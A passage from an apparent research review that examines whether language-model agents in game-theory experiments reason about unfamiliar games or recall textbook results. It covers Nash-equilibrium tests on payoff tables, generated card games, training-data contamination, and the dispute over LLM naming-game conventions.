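Aq lists the row player's average payoff from each row against q, so its largest entry is the most the row player could get by switching. The vector pA lists the row player's average payoff if the column player chose each column, so its smallest entry is the lowest payoff the column player could hold the row player to. The difference between these two entries is zero only at a Nash equilibrium.

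For example, suppose the row player receives these payoffs and the column player loses the same amounts:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | −1 |
| Bottom | −1 | 1 |

This game is matching pennies with one prize raised from 1 to 3. The textbook answer to matching pennies is to choose each side half the time. If both players do that here, Top earns (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and Bottom earns 0, so the largest entry of Aq is 1. Likewise, the smallest entry of pA is 0, so exploitability is 1. In equilibrium, the row player chooses Top one time in three and the column player chooses Left one time in three. Every row and column then gives an average of 1/3, so neither player gains by switching.

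To compare games with different stakes, Nie and colleagues divide exploitability by twice the gap between the largest and smallest payoffs. They count a score below 0.10 as a success, so the textbook answer in the example narrowly fails with a score of 0.125.

Exploitability is a poor measure of success in a social dilemma. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, two cooperators could each gain 2 points by defecting, so their exploitability is 4, while two defectors get the best possible score of 0. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) uses a scale better suited to such games, where 0 is the equilibrium with the lowest payoff and 1 is the best possible result. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, each playing against itself, scored above 0 in nearly all two-player games with two to ten actions. Many open-weight models scored below 0. Playing against a copy probably helps in some of these games, since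 two copies tend to make similar choices.

### A small model on anonymous payoff tables

Nie and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They report that it handled named textbook games perfectly. They then gave it anonymous tables and asked for both players' probabilities in JSON, a strict data format. They used 50 games of each size and counted only the best of the model's four attempts at each game.

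| Share of games solved | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34% | 18% | 2% | 0% |
| Original model, shown three solved examples | 10% | 2% | 0% | not tested |
| Equal probabilities for every move | 18% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Cautious rule | 72% | 74% | 28% | 10% |
| Model trained on solved small games | 100% | 97% | 61% | 32% |
| Model trained on exploitability scores | 85% | 66% | 37% | 18% |

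The cautious rule picks the move whose worst outcome is least bad. The two trained models practised only on 2×2 and 3×3 games. One learned from correct solutions, and the other received only a score based on exploitability. Results from the score-based training varied widely, with three repetitions giving 58%, 40% and 14% on 5×5 games.

Nie and colleagues conclude that the original model was recalling answers to games it knew by name. They suggest that solved examples made it perform worse because it used them as templates instead of working out a method. With examples, it did worse than a player choosing moves uniformly at random, which fits that suggestion, though using examples this way would be copying from the prompt rather than recalling a textbook.

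The training results are good evidence that the model could learn to calculate. To test this, the researchers placed a 3×3 game inside a 12×12 table by adding rows and columns that no sensible player would choose. The model trained on solutions solved 95% of these games, compared with 1% of ordinary 12×12 games and 6% of those where the added cells were random. Shuffling the rows and columns made little difference. However, the 61% success rate on 5×5 games counts the best of four attempts. The rate on the first attempt was 33%, compared with zero for the original model.

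### Familiarity was not the only difference

All the tables are equally anonymous, so the fall from 34% on 2×2 games to 2% on 5×5 games must come mainly from difficulty. The drop from named games to 2×2 tables is better evidence about recall, but several things changed at once there too.

One explanation for the failure is that the new games can require mixed strategies, in which a player chooses moves at random with particular probabilities. In named games such as the prisoner's dilemma, naming one move is enough. This explains less of the failure than it might seem, at least on 2×2 tables, because only one in three 2×2 zero-sum games with four different payoffs requires mixing. Such a game requires it only when the two largest payoffs are diagonally opposite, and the second-largest is equally likely to be in any of the three cells not occupied by the largest.

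The cautious rule, which never mixes, solved 36 of the 50 games, while the model solved 17. The model therefore failed at least 19 games that it could have solved by naming one row and one column. Mixing is needed more often in larger tables, and only about 4% of random 5×5 games have an equilibrium without it.

The answer format is a more serious problem. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, produced a valid answer only 8% of the time and solved about 1% of games, and Nie and colleagues rightly don't treat this as a measure of its reasoning. They don't report a valid-answer rate for the original 9-billion-parameter model. A JSON-only answer also leaves no room for written reasoning, which greatly changed play in the prisoner's dilemma experiments.

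Training can improve a model's strategy in some games and make it worse at formatting its answers in others. Training the model on games of up to 5×5 raised its success rate on 7×7 games from 32% to 62%, but reduced its share of valid answers on 12×12 games from 99% to zero.

A cleaner test would present matching pennies twice in the same format, with and without its name. If the model solved only the named version, neither the need for a mixed strategy nor the JSON format could explain the difference. The current experiment shows that success on named games is weak evidence that this model can calculate an equilibrium, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from unfamiliarity.

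Mixing causes a further problem in sandboxes, where agents must make a move instead of writing down probabilities. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) cites work by Silva in which models could state the equilibrium of matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors but failed to play it. It also confirms that models asked to sample from a given distribution tend to return its most likely value. Researchers testing for recall should therefore generate games with an equilibrium that doesn't require mixing, or score mixed games separately.

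### Frontier models on generated betting games

In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger models on games with new structures. Their program assembles two-player card games from parts such as betting rounds, auctions, simultaneous choices and side bets, and writes a rulebook for each. It then discards games that are too long or lopsided, or that contain rules that almost never apply.

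In one of the 50 games, each player holds three cards from a deck of eight. Between two rounds of betting, a player may peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. At the end, a hand scores the sum of its ranks, plus 3 for a pair of jacks and minus 3 for each king. General knowledge of poker helps, but nobody has published a solution to this game.

The researchers calculated the equilibrium for 27 of the games and had ten models play against an opponent that followed it. Five frontier models lost an average of 0.004 chips per deal, which is indistinguishable from breaking even, while the three weakest models lost 0.88. In 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's decisions, no other move would have earned more against that opponent. So the low scores of a 9-billion-parameter model on payoff tables are weak evidence of what current frontier models can do in unfamiliar games.

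However, breaking even against equilibrium play is easier than achieving low exploitability. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random, but loses every time to one who notices. Shadarevian and colleagues found that the strongest models almost always gave the same answer in the same situation. They estimate that an opponent could use this to win only about 0.06 chips per deal from the best models, assuming those models' other moves follow the equilibrium.

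Shadarevian and colleagues point out that models can't have memorised the solution to a new game, but they can still transfer general strategic knowledge to it, and the study is meant to measure that transfer. There is some evidence that the ranking of models doesn't depend on familiarity with particular games. A game's distance from two well-known simplified forms of poker didn't predict how closely its results matched the overall ranking. The ranking also held on six other new games, including a market and a negotiation. But every game had two players, and the models had no memory of earlier deals, so the results don't show how a group would cooperate over many rounds.

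### Reading the rules of an unfamiliar game

An agent can also fail at a new game because it loses track of the rules. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, gave models the complete rules of 35 games in a formal language and asked for the exact position after five moves. They then replaced meaningful names such as "capture" with generic labels, random strings or unrelated dictionary words, without changing the logic of the games.

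| Exactly correct positions | Original names | Random strings | Generic labels | Unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 64% | 58% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 41% | 43% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39% | 8% | 8% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13% | 6% | 1% | 0% |

Świechowski and colleagues take Gemini's fairly mild decline as a sign that it didn't need to have seen the games before. Every model declined most when the new names were unrelated words, whose ordinary meanings can clash with the rules. If the whole decline came from lost recall, all three renamings should have had about the same effect. Some of it must come from the difficulty of tracking unfamiliar symbols, so a researcher who invents names for a new game should avoid ones that suggest something else.

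In the same experiments, the two Gemini models made a more worrying kind of error by applying a rule that the game "farmers" did not include. Common sense suggests that a player who buys or grows a new commodity loses the one they held before, but the written rules don't say so. An agent that adds such a rule in a sandbox is playing a more conventional game than the one the researcher wrote. Asking it to predict the results of a few moves before the simulation starts would catch many such mistakes.

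### New wording, old content

Companies that train models often try to remove test questions from the training data by searching for matching strings of words. This misses texts that say the same thing in different words. Researchers looked for such texts in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model with public training data. They compared two sets of programming problems with a 1% sample of the main training text and all the text from later training stages. For each problem, they had another model judge whether any of the passages closest in meaning was equivalent.

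They found equivalents for 76% of the items from CodeForces, a collection of programming-contest problems, and for every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. One MBPP exercise asks for a program that flattens a list containing other lists, and the training data contained one that does this in a different way, with almost no wording in common.

The researchers then trained Olmo on rewritten versions of half the puzzles in MuSR, a reasoning test for which they had found no equivalents in the data. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 88% at most. It rose just as much on the other half, although the model had not seen rewritten versions of those puzzles. Performance on a similar test from another source hardly changed. The effect varied by task, and training on rewritten logic-grid puzzles helped little or not at all.

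These are programming tasks and puzzles, and the figures for economic games could differ. But game theory courses have produced many exercises about rival shops, polluting factories and roommates who won't clean, all with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. A researcher's new story about two beekeepers may closely match some of them. The gain on unseen MuSR puzzles also suggests that practice on some problems of one type helps with new problems of that type. If so, a random 2×2 payoff table is less novel than it looks, and researchers would get a stronger test by changing the game's structure than by changing only its payoffs.

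### Choosing what the model has read

With an open model such as Olmo, a researcher can search the training data for a game before using it. The search has to look for similar meanings as well as matching words, and it has to check many of the closest passages. In one study, checking only the closest passage turned up equivalents for 28% of CodeForces items, compared with 76% when checking the closest hundred. Finding nothing in a small search is therefore weak evidence that the game is absent.

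With an open model, a researcher could also train one copy on texts about a newly invented game and another on unrelated texts, then run both in the same sandbox. The difference in their behavior would estimate the effect of reading about the game, much as Ifcher and Zarghamee's lesson experiment did for people.

Another approach is to use a model trained only on text older than the theory. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, describe Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text published before 1930, two decades before the prisoner's dilemma and Asch's conformity experiments. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built a smaller model with an earlier cutoff. They restricted its instruction training to vocabulary from historical documents and wrote a test based on 2,344 historical events to check whether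 later knowledge had leaked in.

Yakura and colleagues note that telling a current model to forget what it knows doesn't reliably remove later knowledge. Further training on old texts doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), a model trained this way produced writing that fooled an automated judge but not human readers.

Yakura and colleagues used Talkie, a historical language model, to study people's beliefs about moral decline. Experiments that put historical models into social dilemmas don't seem to have been published yet, and their results would be hard to interpret. Talkie is less coherent than a frontier model over long conversations, so if it played differently, the cause could be weaker ability rather than not having read the theory. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that no available model differs from a historical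 one only in its training cutoff.

Old text also contains many of the ideas behind the theories. In the eighteenth century, David Hume wrote about neighbours who fail to drain a shared meadow, and in 1833 William Forster Lloyd described overgrazed commons. If Talkie exhausted a shared pasture, it could be recalling Lloyd, though not modern experiments.

A series of models with different training cutoffs would allow a better comparison. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several, including ChronoGPT, which has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. The 11–20 game was published in 2012, so versions from just before and just after that date could play it. If they were able to follow the rules, a sudden change in choices between them would be evidence of recall.

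### Collecting human results for new games

A new game has no human benchmark, but researchers can create one by recruiting people to play it. For *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) used a program to generate 883,320 variations on the 11–20 game by changing the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rule for earning it. Some rules reward undercutting the other player, while others reward matching numbers or an even total. They drew 1,500 of these games at random and recruited 4,500 people to play them, about three per game.

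They had already built a set of agents by giving GPT-4o descriptions of how many steps ahead a person thinks, and had chosen the mix of descriptions that best matched human choices in the original game. On average, these agents gave people's choices in the new games 1.54 times as much probability as plain GPT-4o did, 1.38 times as much as Nash equilibrium did, and 1.48 times as much as a standard model of limited reasoning did. This is evidence that knowledge about human reasoning can transfer to games without published results, though all of these games are variations on one published design.

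The agents' advantage over giving every number equal probability was smaller, at 1.22. So equal probabilities predicted people's choices better than plain GPT-4o did, even though the researchers had blended 20% random choice into GPT-4o's predictions. The scoring heavily penalises confident mistakes, and GPT-4o often kept choosing the same number.

Manning and Horton also built agents that each always chose the same memorised number from 11 to 20. Together, these agents matched the human results for the original game perfectly. They did badly when the range changed to 1 to 10, where none of their numbers was allowed. An agent that copies published results would likewise do very well on the textbook game and badly on the changed version.

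People's choices didn't carry over perfectly either. In the original game, the most common choice was 17, which corresponds to 7 on the new scale, but the new participants most often chose 8. The difference could come from the new participants or the new numbers, so researchers can't safely reuse a human benchmark from a similar game.

Collecting human data for simple games is cheap. Manning and Horton paid each person 50 cents and gave about 1% of them a bonus averaging $23, for a total of roughly $3,300 before fees. But each person made one choice and did not interact with anyone. In a sandbox with four players and ten rounds, each group of four people produces one independent result, and all four need to be online at the same time and for much longer.

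Social scientists may learn little from a generated game, even with human data, because how people share chips in a card game with random rules is of little interest in itself. To support a claim about fisheries or social conventions, a new game has to keep the features that the claim is about, such as a fish stock that regrows or a reward for agreeing. But each feature it keeps makes it more like the scenarios the model has read about.

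## The dispute over whether agents formed conventions or recalled them

In May 2025, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli reported in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* that groups of language-model agents settle on a shared name without anyone directing them. Their experiment used a simple, well-known game. Barrie and Törnberg thought the agents might be repeating what they had read, and called for a wholly new game. Later experiments make it possible to check several of the arguments on both sides.

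### The experiment

Ashery and colleagues had randomly paired agents play the naming game, with +100 points for a match and −50 for a mismatch. Their groups usually had 24 agents, who chose from ten letters as names and each remembered their past five interactions. Each agent saw the letters in a new random order every time. The prompt described a game of 100 rounds between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and never mentioned a group.

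The prompt also told agents to think step by step, but they had to give the letter before the reason, and the program cut off every reply after six tokens (words or parts of words). The agents therefore wrote out no reasoning that researchers could search for mentions of coordination games.

All four models in the study formed conventions, three of them within 15 population rounds. The oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet.

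The researchers then reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. Agents with an empty memory picked each letter about equally often, but groups settled on one more often than the other. Llama 3.1 agents chose M in 5,079 of 10,000 first moves, yet M became the convention in all 40 runs. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias, a group preference that individual agents don't show at the start.

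In a third set of runs, every agent began with a memory full of one letter, and the researchers added a committed minority that always played the other letter. The table combines these results with those for collective bias.

| Model | Runs won by M and by Q | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 and 0 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
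| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 and 0 | 10 of 24 (42%) | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 and 14 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 and 4 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

The evidence of collective bias is weak for Claude, because a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. Claude is also the only model whose tipping point is close to the 25% found in experiments with people. Llama 2 needed two-thirds of the group, a majority, to overturn M.

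Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in Llama 3.1 by recording its choices after every short sequence of play. After a match, an agent repeated its letter 99.4% of the time. After a mismatch, it switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time. Agents treated the two letters almost alike until the third interaction, when they favored M. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M in 84.8% of cases. An unbiased agent would have chosen Q equally often after the same history with the letters swapped, but the Llama agents did so in only 45.1% of cases.

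### The two objections

Barrie and Törnberg first objected to a line of the simulation code that they identified as the deletion rule from the classic version of the game. In that version, which uses simple programs instead of language models, each agent keeps a list of words and says one of them. If the listener has the word too, both delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds it. Deleting the other words makes another match on the same word more likely whatever the model does, so Barrie and Törnberg considered it trivial that agents went on to repeat the word.

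The critics' main objection was data leakage. They gave the rules of the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted the global outcome.

These answers are weaker evidence of recall than they seem. Anyone who understands the payoffs can work out that repeating a successful choice is sensible, and asking how the game will converge suggests that it will. Barrie and Törnberg also didn't ask what to do after a mismatch, which matters more than what to do after a match in a group where most early interactions fail.

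Barrie and Törnberg describe the agents' behaviour as "observationally equivalent" to data leakage, meaning that adaptation and recall would produce the same moves. Ashery and colleagues had tried random six-character strings as names and two other styles of prompt, and the groups still reached a biased consensus. Barrie and Törnberg don't think such changes help, because a model can still recognise the structure of the payoffs. They conclude that the problem is intractable unless researchers control the training data or invent a new game. But changing the payoffs or an agent's history can still help distinguish the two explanations.

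### Whether deleting words explains the agreement

The original paper describes deletion only for the theoretical model that the researchers compared with their agents. The language models' prompt lists all the available letters and the recent history, so, as described, an agent could choose any letter after a match. In August 2025, the same three researchers answered the critique in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025). They defend the deletion rule as an integral part of the standard design but don't explain whether it ever restricted the language models' choices.

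In their more helpful follow-up experiment, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words for all 1,365 possible memories of up to five interactions. They then used these probabilities to simulate groups of agents. A new interaction pushed the oldest one out of memory, and the program deleted nothing else. Groups still reached agreement in almost every combination of model and word pair, so agreement doesn't depend on the deletion rule, at least with two words.

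The objection applies more strongly to *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026). In that design, the model only answers yes or no when asked whether to add a proposed word to its list. If it answers yes, the program deletes every other word from both agents' lists, so the program's rule produces much of the agreement.

Even without deletion, repeating after a match and copying after a mismatch would not be enough to bring a group to agreement. If all agents followed these two habits exactly, an agent about to play Q and one about to play M would swap letters when they met, so the number of agents about to play Q would never change. A group split 12 to 12 would stay split. The agreement must therefore come from departures from these habits, and probably from how agents respond to longer and more mixed histories.

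### One partner or a whole group

That calculation supports the reply's central argument, which is about whom the models thought they were playing with. Flint Ashery and colleagues asked eight models, five times each, whether they faced a single player or a whole population, and every answer was a single player. In Barrie and Törnberg's sample answer, GPT-4.1 had likewise predicted that two players would "lock in" to their first successful choice. If agents in a group did that, some pairs would lock in to one letter and some to another, and the group would never reach the shared convention that this strategy was supposed to explain.

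This is a good argument against the possibility that agents stick to their first success whatever happens, but it is less effective if they have learned a more flexible method, such as choosing the letter that has come up most often in recent rounds. That method works with one partner and usually leads a group to agree, and it also appears in the literature on conventions.

The question about partners is also a weak test, since the prompt mentions only Player 2. The models answered it without a history of play, whereas an agent mid-run might see Player 2 change letters for no apparent reason. According to the reply, some people in the human experiments guessed that their partner had changed. Asking the models the same question with histories from real runs would show whether they guess this too.

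Flint Ashery and colleagues go further and argue that the models can't have relied on prior knowledge, because most research on the naming game concerns large groups. But the models in the probe had recognised a two-player coordination game, and there is plenty of text about such games.

Better evidence comes from a test that Ashery and colleagues ran to see whether instruction training had caused the collective bias. They used Llama 3.1 as it was before that training, with random strings as names. This version had already learned from the general training text, including whatever that text contained about coordination games. Yet after a match it repeated the successful name only about 58% of the time on average, compared with 99.4% for the instruction-trained version with letters as names. Exposure to the literature was evidently not enough to produce the behaviour. The comparison is imperfect,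 because a model without instruction training may have learned what a sensible player would do and still not treat the prompt as a game to play.

### Which letter wins

Flint Ashery and colleagues chose a coordination game partly because knowing the game doesn't determine which name an agent should pick. Nothing in the research literature suggests that agents would settle on M over Q. The collective bias is therefore hard to explain as a remembered result, and Barrie and Törnberg's critique hardly discusses it.

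The training text can still bias agents towards one letter for reasons unrelated to the naming game. When groups of Llama 3 agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they settled on A, which individual agents overwhelmingly preferred before any interaction. The bias towards M is harder to detect because it appears only once agents have some history, but it could have a similar origin.

The reply cites the fact that groups don't always choose the same name as evidence against a built-in bias. But M won every run in two of the four models, and the follow-up by Flint and colleagues shows that larger groups are more predictable. GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63% of runs at the smallest size shown and in all runs at the largest. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to around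 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

So one model's table of responses is enough to predict what a large group will do, but its first choice alone is not. Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay" on their own, but groups of six or more reversed that preference. Interaction affects the result by giving agents histories that bring out their other preferences, but every agent in the group has the same preferences because they all run the same model.

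### Committed minorities and an unprompted switch

Flint Ashery and colleagues argue that agents following a script towards a fixed convention would ignore a minority that kept using another letter. The agents didn't ignore the minority, so the researchers conclude that they must have been responding to what their partners did.

The payoffs strengthen this argument. If a quarter of an agent's partners always play Q and the rest play M, staying with M earns an average of 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 50 = 62.5 points per interaction, while switching to Q loses 12.5. An agent that knew it was in such a group and calculated its best move would therefore keep playing M, as would one that had learned always to maintain a convention. Agents that abandon M are reacting to recent failures, perhaps because they think they have only one partner and that its behavior has changed.

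This still doesn't show where the reaction comes from, because a model could also have learned the advice "try your partner's choice after a failure" from text. The agents are much less likely to have been reproducing the published tipping experiments, since they saw only their own recent interactions, and their tipping points ranged from 2% to 67% instead of clustering around the published 25%.

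Bin Tareaf found similar variation in SILICA's naming game. Of the seven models whose tipping point could be estimated, two tipped at 20% and five at 30% or more. Two others kept their convention against every minority tested, up to 40%. Bin Tareaf concludes that none of the seven matches the human range of 21% to 25%. The two at 20% may miss that range only because of rounding, since five agents out of 24 is 20.8%.

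The reply's most striking evidence is that Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q for M without any committed agents. This contradicts a script in which an established convention lasts. But the researchers, not the agents, had established Q, by filling every agent's memory with it. Of the 40 runs that started from empty memories, none settled on Q. The switch looks like the effect of a strong existing preference for M. Even after two successful rounds with Q, Llama 3.1 agents switched away from it about 1.1% of the time, compared with 0.1% for M.

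### What the exchange left open

Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Ashery and colleagues call a convention emergent if it arises from local interactions without central direction. Agents that had learned a strategy from a textbook could meet that definition, as long as nobody told the group which name to use. Barrie and Törnberg use "spontaneous" to mean that the behaviour doesn't come from prior knowledge of such games. The experiment provides much better evidence that the conventions arose without central direction than that they arose without prior knowledge.

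Nobody in the exchange showed whether knowledge of coordination games changed the agents' choices. The probe shows that the agents can access this knowledge, and the reply shows that a simple form of recall would not produce agreement.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also concede, in a footnote, that leakage may make the ultimatum game unsuitable for testing language models. In their informal experiments in early 2024, most models' responses attributed their choices to the existing literature. Such self-reports are weak evidence, but the concession limits their defence, which depends on a game having several equally good answers. Many sandboxes use games for which the literature reports one typical result.

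### When every agent sees the same list

SILICA's naming game at first seemed to provide much stronger evidence of recall. Six models formed a convention after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which Bin Tareaf's rule could detect one. The program kept detailed records for five of these models, and in all five, both agents chose the first name in the list in each of the first 20 interactions. Two agents choosing at random from ten names would match one time in ten. Simple programs playing the classic game take a median of 2,076 interactions to form a convention, about 40 times as many as these agents took. Bin Tareaf initially concluded that the agents were retrieving a convention rather than forming one.

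Then a check of the transcripts suggested another cause. Every agent had seen the same ten names in the same order, and when the program couldn't read a reply, it recorded the first name on the list. Agents that tended to pick the first item would have agreed at once, whether or not they had read about a naming game.

Bin Tareaf therefore gave each agent its own shuffled list and replaced unreadable replies with a random name. Seven of the eight models still reached a convention in all three runs. The five that had agreed instantly before now needed 75 to 129 interactions, and Gemma-2 went from 130 to 250. The eighth, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed in only two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long as before.

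Bin Tareaf summarises the delay as 1.5 to 2.6 times for all seven reliable models, but elsewhere reports that R1-Distill, the one trained to reason, took no longer than before, so only six slowed down. R1-Distill instead changed its choice, settling on A with the fixed list and on E with the shuffled ones. The other six each kept the same name, so they must have preferred the name itself and not just its position.

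The shuffled lists overturned the first conclusion because they revealed a short period of disagreement that the common order had hidden. The rule requires at least 48 matches in the last 50 interactions, so a group that finished after 75 had almost all of its mismatches in the first 25. With 24 agents, that is about two interactions each. The slowest of the five groups had about 79 interactions before its final 50, or between six and seven per agent. The agents did have some disagreement to resolve, but a shared preference accounted for most of their agreement.

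This correction doesn't undermine the original experiment, because every agent in it already saw a new random order each time. In SILICA, Bin Tareaf changed both the list and the treatment of unreadable replies, so some of the delay could come from the second change. Testing each change separately would show how much, and more than three runs per model would make the estimates more reliable.

### A preference shared by copies

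Copies of one model can agree without negotiating or recalling a naming game, because they tend to choose the same names. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured this by asking 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a letter. Some only had to give a valid answer, some were rewarded for matching another participant, and some were rewarded for differing. The models answered each question 50 times in separate conversations, so no answer could influence another.

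| Chance that two answers agree | No reward for matching or differing | Matching pays | Differing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Copies of the same model agreed more than half the time before interacting. A group of 24 copies can therefore begin a naming game much closer to agreement than a group of people, so how quickly it reaches a convention is poor evidence of social interaction. Using different models reduces this head start but doesn't remove it, since they still agreed 37% of the time, well above the human figure.

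The rewards also changed the answers, so fixed preferences can't explain everything. When the models were asked to pick a number, 1 made up 6% of their choices if matching earned nothing and 79% if matching was rewarded. People do something similar. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of focal points to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that people often coordinate on an option that stands out. The choice alone doesn't show whether a model picked 1 because it had read Schelling or because it worked out that 1 stands out.

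Models differed widely in how they responded to rewards. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 85% of the time when matching was rewarded and 12% when differing was rewarded. Copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 92% and 93% of the time, so the reward made almost no difference. A group of such agents would form a convention under any payoffs. This may be why SILICA's groups kept agreeing on a name even when agreement lost them points, a result that could otherwise be mistaken for recall of a script.

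Researchers can check for a shared preference before the agents interact. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), which studies naming games on small networks, includes a check that agents don't start with a strong preference for one symbol. That check would have caught the preference for A, but not the one for M, because Llama 3.1's first choices were almost evenly split. To catch the preference for M, researchers also have to give an agent pairs of histories that are identical except that the two names are swapped. If the model treats the names as interchangeable, its choices should swap too.

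## Why knowing a textbook result does not guarantee reproducing it

Knowledge of a published result doesn't by itself make a model's agents reproduce it, though the simplest recall explanation assumes it does. A published result usually describes a whole group, or a difference between two groups, while each agent only has to choose its next move from what it can see. When researchers have compared models' knowledge with their agents' behavior, they have often found mismatches.

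### Predicting an effect and producing it

In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) built a test called REFLEX from 30 classic studies of cooperation, markets, networks and social influence. Each task has versions that differ in one respect, such as whether group members can punish one another. In one part, a model reads a description of the study and predicts whether the change will raise or lower the outcome. In the other part, four to sixteen copies of the model take part in each version, seeing only what a participant would see. The researchers then compare the average outcomes.

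All eight models were worse at producing the effects found in human studies than at predicting them. A result is aligned if the effect has the same direction as in the human study, and reversed if it has the opposite direction. The score is the share of aligned results minus the share of reversed ones, so it runs from −1 to 1, and random guessing gives about 0. GLM-5.3, the best of the eight, predicted the right direction 92.0% of the time and the wrong one 7.3% of the time, for a score of 0.847. When its agents had to produce the effects, 66.0% of results were aligned and 20.7% were reversed, for a score of 0.453. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.800 at predicting effects and 0.293 at producing them.

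The prediction scores are less impressive than they look, because the human result was an increase in 27 of the 30 tasks. Always predicting an increase would score 27/30 − 3/30 = 0.80, provided the questions were phrased in that direction, and only GLM-5.3 scored higher. The simulation scores may be too low. Any difference between conditions, however small, counts as aligned or reversed, so random variation between runs pulls the score towards zero.

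A model can recognise a study without knowing its numbers. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) used a survey experiment that told Americans how many of their compatriots think people should try to fight global warming. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised the experiment in all 20 calls but scored zero for recalling the published figure of 79%.

Zheng and colleagues tested the recall explanation most directly by putting GLM-5.3's own prediction into its agents' prompts. The score rose only from 0.453 to 0.520, which could be due to chance, although the uncertainty is wide enough to allow an improvement of up to 0.23. The hint might not help much because the prediction is about a difference between two conditions, and each agent takes part in only one. For example, an agent told that punishment raises contributions would still need an estimate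 of how much people contribute without it.

The prompt's wording affected the score more than the hint did. Across paraphrases of the instruction that gave agents their role, the score ranged from 0.220 to 0.593, a spread almost as wide as GLM-5.3's gap between predicting results and producing them.

The tasks were possible. Zheng and colleagues also showed GLM-5.3 how each environment worked and had it write fixed decision rules for the participants. Simple programs that followed those rules scored 0.853. The model was evidently much better at designing a group that behaves like people than at playing the members one at a time.

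### How individual choices add up to a different group result

Zheng and colleagues think that small errors accumulate between an individual's choice and the group's outcome. They graded the tasks from 1 to 4 by the number of steps in between. At level 1, the change affects a single action directly. At level 4, the outcome may depend on agents building on one another's designs over many rounds. The simulated effect fell by about half a standard deviation with each additional level.

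The published task scores average roughly 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 for the four levels. The trend is plausible but is based on few tasks. Only four are at level 1, and two of those have perfect scores while another has a score of zero. The researchers also assigned the levels by hand, though without using the simulation results.

A constructed example in the same paper shows how simulated individuals can behave exactly like people while the group does the opposite of a human group. Two players each choose 0 or 1 in two rounds, and they succeed if their second choices match. Both choose at random in the first round, and player 1 then repeats that choice. If player 2 can't see player 1's first choice, player 2 repeats their own, whether human or model, and the pair succeeds half the time. If player 2 can see it, a human copies it and the pair always succeeds, while the model picks the other number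 and the pair always fails.

| | Each player's chance of choosing 1 | Success when the choice is hidden | Success when it is visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Two agents | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Each player chooses 1 half the time in every round and every condition, so comparing individual choice rates would show no difference between people and agents. Yet showing player 1's choice to player 2 raises success by 50 percentage points among people and lowers it by 50 among agents. The two groups differ in how player 2 responds to player 1, which individual choice rates don't measure.

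Something similar happened in a simulation of how a new behaviour spreads. In the human experiment, the behaviour spread further in a clustered network, where people's contacts also know each other, than in a random one. In one run with agents, half of those who heard about the behaviour adopted it in each network. But in the clustered network, the agents linking one neighbourhood to the rest did not adopt it, so only 8 of the 14 agents heard about it, compared with all 14 in the random network. Final adoption was 29% in the clustered network and 50% in the random one, the reverse of the human result. Of five such runs, three reversed the human result, one matched it and one showed no difference between the networks.

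A model could therefore have learned exactly how often people cooperate in an experiment and still fail to reproduce what the group did. Flint Ashery and colleagues similarly argued that a strategy learned for one partner would not lead a whole population to agree on a name.

### Human openings without the human decline

SILICA shows the same problem in the public goods game, where people's contributions decline over the rounds. Bin Tareaf counted a model as matching only if its average was reliably within 10 percentage points of the human figure. Eight of the eleven models with enough data matched in the first round, and none matched in the last.

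| Average contribution | First round | Tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 15% |
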